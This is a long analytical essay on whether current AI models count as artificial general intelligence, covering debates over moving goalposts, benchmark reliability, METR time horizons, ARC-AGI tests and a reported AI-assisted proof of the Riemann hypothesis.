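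They judged that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two. They concluded that if individual humans have general intelligence, these models do too. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accepted that there is no sharp threshold but argued that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of excerpts from the article, includes their complaint that critics' hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" amount to a dogmatic commitment to scepticism.

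Most of the replies to objections point to a human, or an imagined mind, with the same weakness. Models state falsehoods confidently, but people also have false memories. The physicist Stephen Hawking is the reply to the objection that models have no body, since he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models act only when someone prompts them, but so would an oracle that answered every question correctly. They also need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one.

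Each reply has some force, but someone who accepted all of them might wonder which failure would count against a model. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, suggested that general intelligence might require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, which the oracle does not do. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues shift their definition. They start with a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", but when critics point to cognitive tasks that involve a body, Chen and colleagues call the demand anthropocentric, even though their own definition was already about humans. Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise object that the claim depends on redefining what AGI has historically meant. Under Popper's rule about changed definitions, a supporter who removes bodily tasks from the domain has made a new claim, as has a critic who adds them.

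### One person, one system and everyone's abilities

The argument that critics apply a double standard is easiest to test with an example. Suppose that researchers build a list of 1,000 tasks from the abilities of all humans together. Nearly every adult can do 100 of them, such as following a short story or noticing that a friend has changed the subject. The other 900 come from specialists, who each contribute something that takes years to learn. The researchers give the list to an experienced nurse and to an AI system, with these invented results:

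| | Common tasks (100) | Specialist tasks (900) | All tasks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 99 | 21 | 120 |
| AI system | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The system's 200 failures are not enough to show that it lacks general intelligence, because the nurse has 880 and nobody doubts that she is generally intelligent. The double-standard argument is right about that. If the reference human is an ordinary adult, the argument also rules out the system's 180 specialist failures as evidence against its general intelligence.

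It does not excuse the other 20. The nurse can do almost all the common tasks, so a critic who cites the system's failures on them is applying a standard she meets. Some of the 20 may need hands, and supporters could reply that Hawking could not do those either. But that reply does not cover failures like losing track of who said what. The total score does not show this problem, because the system's knowledge of tax law and organic chemistry offsets its failures at everyday tasks.

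A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) cited Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 specialist questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. He noted that models had scored between 2% and 14%, and saw ample room for improvement. Those scores were from early 2025, and later models have scored far higher. Even the early scores were weak evidence that the models fell short of an ordinary person, since hardly anyone could answer questions at that level in more than a few subjects.

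Another commenter there replied that the comparison with one person is unfair in the other direction, because an AI system has data, memory and energy that no human has, and a person with the same resources ought to do at least as well. He likened the usual comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. His argument is a good reason to be less impressed by the 720 specialist successes. It may also make the 180 failures more significant, because we might expect the nurse to do nearly all of those tasks if she had read as much as the system. The story of the slow chess master does not fully resolve this objection, since the amount of practice is what matters under a definition based on efficient learning.

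Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, reject the individual as the unit of comparison because they regard human intelligence as social, embodied and collective. They dispute the claim that AI is about to surpass human intelligence, and the full list of 1,000 tasks is a fair test of that claim. The list is also a fair test for a critic who announces in advance that AGI must match the best human in every field, which the Leiter Reports discussion includes as a reasonable standard. But if a machine fails to meet that standard, the critic cannot conclude that it lacks something every adult has.

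### Whether people and language models are comparable

Several critics reject the double-standard argument's assumption that the same performance is equally good evidence of intelligence in a person and in a machine. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat both the human mind and language models as black boxes that we judge by their outputs, although only the human mind is one. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens (words or pieces of words). Vannacci argues that this mechanism explains what the models do, so we need not suppose that they understand anything. He accepts that AGI is possible, but would require evidence that a system's known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

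It is hard to see how any computer could supply such evidence, since its outputs always follow from its operations. People would fail the same test if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. As with Turing's onion, a full explanation would count against intelligence. Vannacci may also overstate what engineers know. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers, told Erika Johnson that they lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. We can know that a network learned by predicting text without knowing how it now produces a proof.

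The philosopher Edward Feser goes further in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), where he compares AI to stage magic. However good the tricks become, we know that they only simulate magic, because they rely on sleight of hand and illusion. He argues that computers respond to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning, so better performance only makes the simulation of intelligence more convincing. Agüera y Arcas holds the opposite view. Poggio Lab at MIT, in its introduction to an interview with him, summarises it as the view that intelligence is prediction, whatever does the predicting, and that language models are really intelligent.

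No performance by an AI system could refute Feser's claim, and he does not suggest otherwise. He calls it a conceptual point about how computers work and denies that it competes with other hypotheses to explain the evidence. His position is "never" rather than "not yet", so the complaint that critics keep moving the standard does not apply to him. But the failures of today's systems cannot support his conclusion either, because he holds that even a flawless system would be a simulation.

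The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who took part in both online discussions, gives a more moderate reply. He points out that an enormous look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible message, could pass any typed test without being intelligent at all, so outputs alone cannot define intelligence. We infer intelligence in other people partly because we know that they are like us, and Maudlin thinks we are right to use that knowledge. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell us that an apple grew on a tree, but we would look harder if we knew that many people had been making convincing fakes.

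This is the best answer to the double-standard argument, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already accepted part of it when they wrote about law exams. A nurse who follows a complicated story can almost certainly follow a simple one, because we know how abilities go together in people. We know much less about how they go together in language models, so it is not biased to ask for a wider range of tests before drawing the same conclusion. But testers can find out which abilities go together in models, so this does not justify demanding more tests endlessly. Maudlin would not be satisfied by such findings. When a reader asked whether a system that worked very differently from us could ever count as intelligent on its performance alone, he said no.

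### Whether the question has an answer

Others think Chen and colleagues asked a bad question. *Turing cycles*, a short reply on a personal website, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities. It adds that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake such a collection for a single thing. AI could then have human-level intelligence in one sense and lack it in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with subhuman ones.

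A commenter on Leiter Reports who works on computer vision compared "human intelligence" to "game", the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a word that people use without trouble but cannot define. He imagined aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. Some people say that it is a game because the aliens do it for fun, others say that it is not because it involves no choices, and watching the aliens for longer would not settle the argument.

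If disputes about AGI are like this, critics who say "not yet" are not avoiding refutation, because no fact about the system would settle the matter. But "not yet" implies that there is something definite for AI to become, so these critics would have to stop saying it and instead say which abilities they think a system lacks.

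## The case that the remaining failures are real evidence against AGI

In their reply to the San Diego researchers, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that today's systems lack lasting goals, reasoning over long stretches of work, and reliability in unfamiliar conditions without a person to set the task and correct the mistakes. They consider these failures central because generality was always the point of AGI. If they are right, a supporter cannot answer a failure on an unfamiliar task by pointing to successes on familiar ones.

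They support this with a history of the term. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Ben Goertzel, another early user of the term AGI, also emphasised open-ended learning over success on a fixed set of tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that supporters later weakened the idea by equating AGI with either high benchmark scores or doing a large share of economically useful work.

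In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus insists that he has not changed his standard for AGI. In May 2023 he defined it as any flexible, general intelligence whose resourcefulness and reliability are "comparable to (or beyond)" those of humans, and he reports that Goertzel and Legg both approved. He objects to economic definitions because a company could automate every job with a separate specialised system and still have no general intelligence. He adds that if $100 billion in profits were enough, Apple's iPhone would have qualified as AGI long ago.

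The history only partly supports Marcus. OpenAI's economic definition, from its 2018 charter, is newer than Legg and Hutter's but five years older than the wording he defends. His wording also doesn't specify how reliable a system must be to count as "comparable", though he promises to be satisfied when one meets it.

### Why failures outside the tests count for more

Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly argue that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of flexibility. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them. A system could therefore score highly because it is general or because its developers prepared it for the test.

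Unfamiliar tasks are more informative than familiar ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a general system would pass 95% of the tasks its developers trained it for and 90% of other tasks, while a well-trained but narrow system would pass 95% and 40%. A success on a familiar task is equally likely from either system, so it doesn't help us tell which one we have. A failure on an unfamiliar task is six times as likely from the narrow system (60% against 10%). But critics have to apply the same arithmetic to successes, and five in a row on unrelated, unfamiliar tasks would be about 58 times as likely from the general system.

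Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite several studies in which good scores hid a weakness. In one, medical models kept answering correctly after researchers removed information they should have needed, yet became unstable when the questions changed slightly. In another, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable but reached their judgements differently. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. A test that scored only the verdicts would have missed this difference. In an older example, from 1964, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could do the same with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

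Benchmarks can also make a system look worse than it is. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems that companies had widely used to advertise their models. Models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory, which suggests they had seen the answers in training. But OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. Many of the apparent failures were therefore due to flaws in the benchmark, so critics need to check failures as carefully as successes.

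The economic evidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this forecast depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested capability more directly by giving six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, where she works. None of the models, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The tasks come from only one organisation, but developers are unlikely to have trained their models for them.

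### The residual gap

The ARC Prize Foundation chooses its tests by looking for what AI still cannot do. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says its benchmarks are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. It defines AGI as covering every skill that a human can learn, so the skills a system still lacks show how far it has to go, and the ones it already has are of little interest. ARC Prize therefore replaces or extends its benchmark as AI improves.

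This would be unfair if ARC Prize just collected difficult puzzles. To prevent that, it tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and kept only environments that people can solve. It also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, so this reservation predates Astra's success. Its reason is that the environments have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

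Testers who look for the gap may not find it where they expect. Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that AI would need many more actions than people to solve an unfamiliar environment, even when it succeeded. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had failed. A test whose results can contradict its designers' predictions is much better evidence than a list of amusing mistakes.

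The next tests may be harder to justify as tests of AGI. ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors. Most people have never made a significant innovation, and no human has redesigned their own brain. Failing either test would show that AI falls short of superintelligence, but it would show that AI falls short of an ordinary human only if the designers again found tasks that ordinary people can do.

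### When a passed test turns out to be a poor one

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends critics who add new demands after a success, as long as the success has taught them something. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) admits that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain, wrongly, that it could automate half of knowledge work. People had thought that the main obstacles to AGI were general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning. AI companies had made great progress on all three, but their models were still far from completely automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which is Patel's definition of AGI. He concludes that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised.

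This is reasonable because nobody cared about those abilities only for their own sake. They were proxies, which people measure because they expect them to go along with something harder to measure. If a system has the proxy and still can't do the job, the proxy was a bad one, as chess was, and it would be irrational to declare that the system can do the job after all.

Patel thinks the main ability AI lacks is learning on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Patel responds that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job, such as learning how one laboratory prepares its slides.

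The researcher was probably right about the slides, and could have said the same about each further example the biologist gave. But if a system needs new training for each one, that need is itself a single failure. Patel has in effect replaced an endless list of missing skills with one missing ability, which testers can measure by giving a system an unfamiliar job and the feedback a new employee would get.

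Patel dismisses as "cope" the reply that companies are slow to adopt new technology. He cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants join a new economy without much delay, and argues that a real AGI would be even easier to take on because it could read all of a company's files in minutes. The comparison is good but not conclusive, because employers already know how to supervise a person and who is responsible for that person's mistakes. Low revenue is some evidence that an ability is missing, but it can't show which one.

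Patel also expects to do the same thing again. He predicts that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on learning at work and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he will say AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z". He bases this forecast on what happened before. His definition would not have changed, since the target would still be 95% of knowledge-work jobs, as it was in 2025. But nobody can test a system for X, Y and Z until he says what they are, so the prediction is not evidence that anything will be missing.

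### When adding to the list is legitimate

Critics may fairly add a demand under four conditions:

1. The demand follows from the definition they were already using. Marcus may ask for reliability, because it is in his 2023 definition. Someone who defined AGI by exam results may not, unless they admit that they are now making a different claim.
2. They state it before they know the result. If a success has just shown that an old test was poor, they can still propose a better one, but it should then apply to the next system as well, without further changes.
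3. The reference human meets it. If the comparison is with an ordinary adult, critics may ask a system to learn a new office routine in a day, but not to win a Nobel Prize.
4. It comes from a theory that says which failures will persist. A list of current failures only describes today's systems. A theory explains why they fail at those things, and so predicts which failures the next model will still have and which will disappear.

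Failing to meet a demand is evidence against AGI only if the demand is relevant to the definition and the reference human can meet it. A failure that meets both conditions still counts against AGI if nobody predicted it, and it may be important. But without a prediction, it doesn't support the critics' general view of AI.

Patel's demand for learning at work meets the conditions fairly well. Most jobs require it, ordinary employees do it, and he stated it in advance. He also argues that current methods do not produce it because companies train models on skills they have chosen beforehand and on outcomes a computer can check, while most jobs depend on details that nobody outside the workplace knows. "X, Y, and Z" satisfies none of these conditions yet.

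### Reliability as a tail inside each task

A system can also have a long tail of failures within a single task. "It can draft a contract" might mean that it succeeds 99 times in 100 or only half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success depends on task length, which is the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time the model spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

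The horizon depends heavily on the percentage chosen. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives 12 hours at 50% reliability and only 70 minutes at 80%. It attributes these figures to GPT-6 Astra, but the 12 hours match Cotra's figure for Opus 4.6, so both probably belong to that model. For Anthropic's later Claude Mythos, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

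METR does not publish a 99% horizon, although many employers would want one. It fits a curve on which the odds of success rise steadily as tasks get shorter. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is 70 minutes, making a task about ten times shorter raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. On the same curve, odds of 99:1 would require a task about 2,300 times shorter than 12 hours, or roughly 20 seconds long. This estimate is not credible because it extends the curve far beyond those two points, and METR explains that measuring such a horizon would take many more very short tasks. A few broken tasks could also change the answer completely. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which would mean that the 99% horizon is also growing quickly, from a much lower starting point.

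A 50% horizon also combines two kinds of failure, unreliability and inability. METR looked at how GPT-5, an older OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results show unreliability. The consistent failures show gaps in what the model can do, and trying again would not help.

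Unreliability matters most in long jobs. A system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete a five-step job only 33% of the time, if failures are independent and it never corrects one. At 99% per step, it would complete the job 95% of the time. This is why a model can look excellent in a demonstration and still be of little use to someone who needs it to work unsupervised for a week.

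A model's failure rate is evidence against AGI, however, only if it is higher than the reference human's. METR calculates how long a task takes people from their successful attempts, so a time horizon does not measure how often those people failed. An expert who got a two-hour task right only 80% of the time would be no more reliable than a model with an 80% horizon of two hours. Critics who appeal to reliability therefore need the human success rate on the same tasks. An employer might reasonably want a higher rate than any human achieves, but that requirement has no bearing on whether a model is AGI.

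METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR-style horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. This gap suggests that success on tidy tasks exaggerates what models can do on untidy ones, but it does not show that METR's own measurements were wrong, because Naam extrapolated the estimates from Epoch's capability index.

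The limits of the measurement have become clearer as models have improved. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, because models could now do most of the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

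Models did less well on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is specialist work, so failing at it is weak evidence that a system falls short of an ordinary adult. But the results fit some critics' expectation that AI would improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

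### Marcus and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the same day as METR's update, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. His main reasons were that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that mathematics has tools for checking answers that most other fields lack.

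The tools he had in mind are Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics written in it. Because Lean rejects wrong steps, an AI system can make many attempts and keep what works. Nobody has anything similar for negotiating a contract or treating a patient. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on this kind of checking would help more with mathematics than with other fields.

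If so, this part of his response applies an earlier prediction rather than making a new demand. That prediction has done well so far, since the models METR tested were also better at work a computer can check than at work that requires judgement. His argument here meets the fourth condition better than most criticism of AI does, because it explains why some failures should persist and others should not.

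But the same theory can lead to the opposite conclusion. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, who expects the methods to generalise to anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes improving AI itself. He and Marcus agree that AI's success depends on whether people can check the results, but disagree about how much of the world people can check. If researchers find good automatic tests for medicine or business, Marcus's theory gives no reason to expect AI to keep failing there. Marcus's comparison of the proof with Deep Blue's victory at chess also goes too far, because Claude is a language model that people use for many kinds of work, and only Lean and mathlib are specific to mathematics.

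The argument about human guidance is weaker as evidence against AGI. Marcus writes that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had made a similar objection earlier in 2026, that models depend on people to formulate tasks and correct mistakes. But no human had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, with or without guidance. If a doctoral student had proved it with months of advice from a supervisor, nobody would cite the advice as proof that the student lacked general intelligence.

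It would be fairer to demand the independence that people in ordinary jobs have, such as noticing that an approach is failing and trying another without being told. Guidance from an expert may show that Claude lacked some of that independence. To find out, researchers would need to know which decisions Alpöge made because Claude could not, and which he made to save time.

Marcus's record before November is also mixed. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus's theory implied that mathematics would benefit more than other fields, but he evidently did not expect it to benefit this much. Others also expected a solution to take longer. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was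 that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050.

The proof also removes one of the critics' earlier arguments. When models solved some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that the models had mainly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. The argument about obscurity doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which is famous. Marcus still maintains that the proof has not yet produced new techniques or general lessons. Mathematicians can confirm or refute that claim as they study the proof.

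He has changed his emphasis in one respect. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed several tests of AGI, including understanding films and novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. If computer-checkable mathematics is a special case, passing the last test would be weaker evidence of generality than he and Davis suggested. The two positions are not quite inconsistent, because translating a proof written for human readers requires understanding it, and the other tests did not involve mathematics. But it would be unfair to keep the proof test on the list while systems fail it and then dismiss it once they pass.

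### Critics who think AGI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, and their argument does not depend on what any current system can do. In their view, human intelligence comes from a living body in a natural and social environment, a complex system whose behaviour mathematics can describe only partially. Computers run mathematical models, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of human intelligence, no computer can reproduce it, however fast.

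The technical part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But over many rounds, a single player will usually have about one win for every loss, and each such pair multiplies their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. Nearly everyone therefore ends up with almost nothing, even though the average grows.

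Averages over many cases can be a poor guide to how one case will develop. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, and its guarantees hold only if new data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations outside that distribution, so good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future.

This shows only that success is not guaranteed, not that it is impossible. People also learn from the past and have no guarantee about the future, yet Landgrebe and Smith agree that the human brain responds well to new situations. To rule out AGI, they must also claim that a machine could do so only if someone had an adequate mathematical model of the whole system that produces human intelligence. Supporters of AGI can deny this, because a machine might match human performance without working the way people do.

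Landgrebe and Smith call their thesis "modal and universal", meaning that it is about what any machine could ever do, and they accept that a flawed benchmark or a low score today does not establish it. They are less careful when they predict that continually renewed tests, with material kept out of training, will provide evidence that machines cannot become intelligent. They are also confident that nobody can design a test that would detect lasting reliability without developers learning to game it. If no result on such a test could count in favour of AGI, a bad result can't count against it either.

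One of their predictions is specific enough to check. They expect machines to be unable to cope with sequences of text absent from the training material. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced six weeks after they wrote, was not in any training material because it did not yet exist. They could answer that explicit rules can describe mathematics but not human life, a distinction their theory does make. They would then have to limit the prediction to text about complex systems and say what a machine would have to do with such text to count as coping.

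Marcus doesn't have this difficulty, because he accepts that a machine could meet his definition and says he will be satisfied when one does. He treats a failure today as evidence about today's systems, and the next system might not fail in the same way. He could not adopt Landgrebe and Smith's argument without withdrawing his promise to be satisfied.

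## The case for giving up the concept of AGI

Marcus thinks AGI has not arrived, and Landgrebe and Smith think it never will, but all three treat it as a definite property that a machine either has or lacks. Others doubt this and think critics can always add to the list of failures because nothing determines what belongs on it. They think more testing would not fix this.

Critics of the concept want to give up different parts of it. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity in which a machine could equal a human. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv object to the word "general" because they don't think humans are general either. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, keep "general" but drop "intelligence".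 The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, expect AI to change the economy over decades but deny that there will be a recognisable moment when AGI arrives.

### No single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, an idea close to Legg and Hutter's. Every creature does well in some environments and badly in others. Humans cannot sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that judging a machine by the tasks humans happen to favour is as unfair as a dolphin judging humans by its own tasks.

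To give a system an overall score, someone would have to divide the possible tasks into types, give each type a weight and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such formula would be arbitrary, because another formula, just as plausible, would give a very different score. These invented figures show how:

| | Knowledge and language | Learning unfamiliar tasks | Physical skill | Total with weights of 70%, 20%, 10% | Total with weights of 30%, 40%, 30% |
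|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 95 | 60 | 10 | 79.5 | 55.5 |
| Adult | 60 | 80 | 90 | 67 | 77 |
| Chess program | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The AI system is well above the human level with one set of weights and well below it with the other. We learn nothing new about the system by switching weights, and neither set is obviously wrong.

The chess program, however, scores lower than the adult in every column, so it ranks lower under any weighting. The lack of a correct weighting matters only when each side is better at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something like this when they say that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. Their argument therefore implies that "human-level" is arbitrary for systems with uneven abilities, including every current model, but not that all comparisons are arbitrary.

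Even if a future system beat the adult in all three columns, a critic could split "physical skill" into a hundred smaller skills and look for one where the adult still wins. To rule this out, the system would have to win in every column that anyone could add, which brings back the long-tail objection.

### Adversarial examples and optical illusions

Image classifiers are programs that label pictures. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described a way to make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. Many critics concluded that classifiers had never learned what the labels meant. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks convincing only from the front. In 2018, Marcus cited adversarial examples as evidence that people were crediting these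 systems with concepts they did not have.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply with a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. In one experiment, the researchers altered pictures of dogs, for example, until a classifier classified them as cats, and then labelled them "cat". They trained a new classifier only on pictures that looked mislabelled in this way, and it still did fairly well on ordinary photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about cats, in patterns that people cannot see. The original classifier had been responding to these patterns. Its method was different from ours, so we should expect it to fail in different places.

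According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, critics who dismiss classifiers because of these errors are probably assuming that intelligence is a single quantity, so a machine that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle must be far less intelligent than us. If intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only a blind spot. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. A creature immune to them might find us ridiculous, but nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

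This is a good answer to someone who argues from one strange error, and it supports the point of French's seagull test, that something can be unlike us and still be intelligent. But the comparison with illusions leaves out people's ability to check and correct their errors. Someone who thinks one of two equal lines is longer can measure both and trust the ruler over her eyes, while a simple image classifier can't check its answer. Noticing and correcting one's own mistakes is plausibly a large part of general intelligence, so a critic would learn more by giving a system the means to discover its error and seeing whether it does.

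Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to successes. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but a score that goes along with wider abilities in people need not do so in a machine. The same applies to the law exam that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mentioned. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore warn both sceptics and enthusiasts against inferring too much, whether from a bizarre failure or a high score.

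Both warnings concern a single task or a small range of tasks. A critic who has found failures of many unrelated kinds can accept Chilson and Schwitzgebel's whole argument and still conclude that the system is not very general. They don't say how many kinds of failure would be enough, and on their view they couldn't, because any threshold would be as arbitrary as the weights.

### Whether humans are general

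Goldfeder and his co-authors distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, from planning to fine hand movements. The other is that humanity as a whole can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because both depend on defining "general" by the range of human abilities, so humans meet the definition automatically.

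Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer very hard to write a program that plays much better. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects. These tasks feel easier to us than chess, but they are harder for computers. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that we seem general to ourselves because we cannot perceive what we are unable to do.

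Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to this argument in December 2025, saying that the brain is extremely general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may be right, since Hassabis assumes unlimited resources and they don't. But no failure could ever refute his version, and the promise that a model could learn any skill with enough training has the same weakness.

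But even if humans are specialised, a more accurate name for the goal, such as "human-range AI", would not shorten the list of things humans can do.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They propose to measure it by how fast the system learns new skills, partly because the long tail of possible skills is effectively unlimited and testing them individually would never end.

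This only partly avoids the problem. The definition keeps the phrase "any task humans can do", requires the system to surpass humans at all of them, and adds an open list of non-human tasks, so no record of successes could prove that a system meets it. Testers can time a system as it learns one skill, but it might learn a programming language in seconds and take months to learn to tie a shoelace. Calculating an overall speed would again require weighting the skills.

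Goldfeder and colleagues exclude pointless tasks by requiring "utility", which they leave undefined. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards. They reject the definition in OpenAI's charter, which uses economic value, because they say anyone evaluating a system would need an ever-growing set of tasks. Their own definition has the same difficulty until someone decides which tasks are useful.

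They also predict that specialised systems will do better than general ones, so the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made great progress in predicting protein structures because its designers concentrated on that problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against this prediction, because Alpöge produced it with Claude, a general-purpose model.

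### Generality without intelligence

Dhar and colleagues find three assumptions in the usual tests of machine intelligence:

- **Generality:** a good system should do well at a wide range of tasks.
- **Stability:** there is a fixed set of tasks that testers can rely on to represent the rest.
- **Realism:** intelligence is a real capacity inside the system, and explains why it succeeds.

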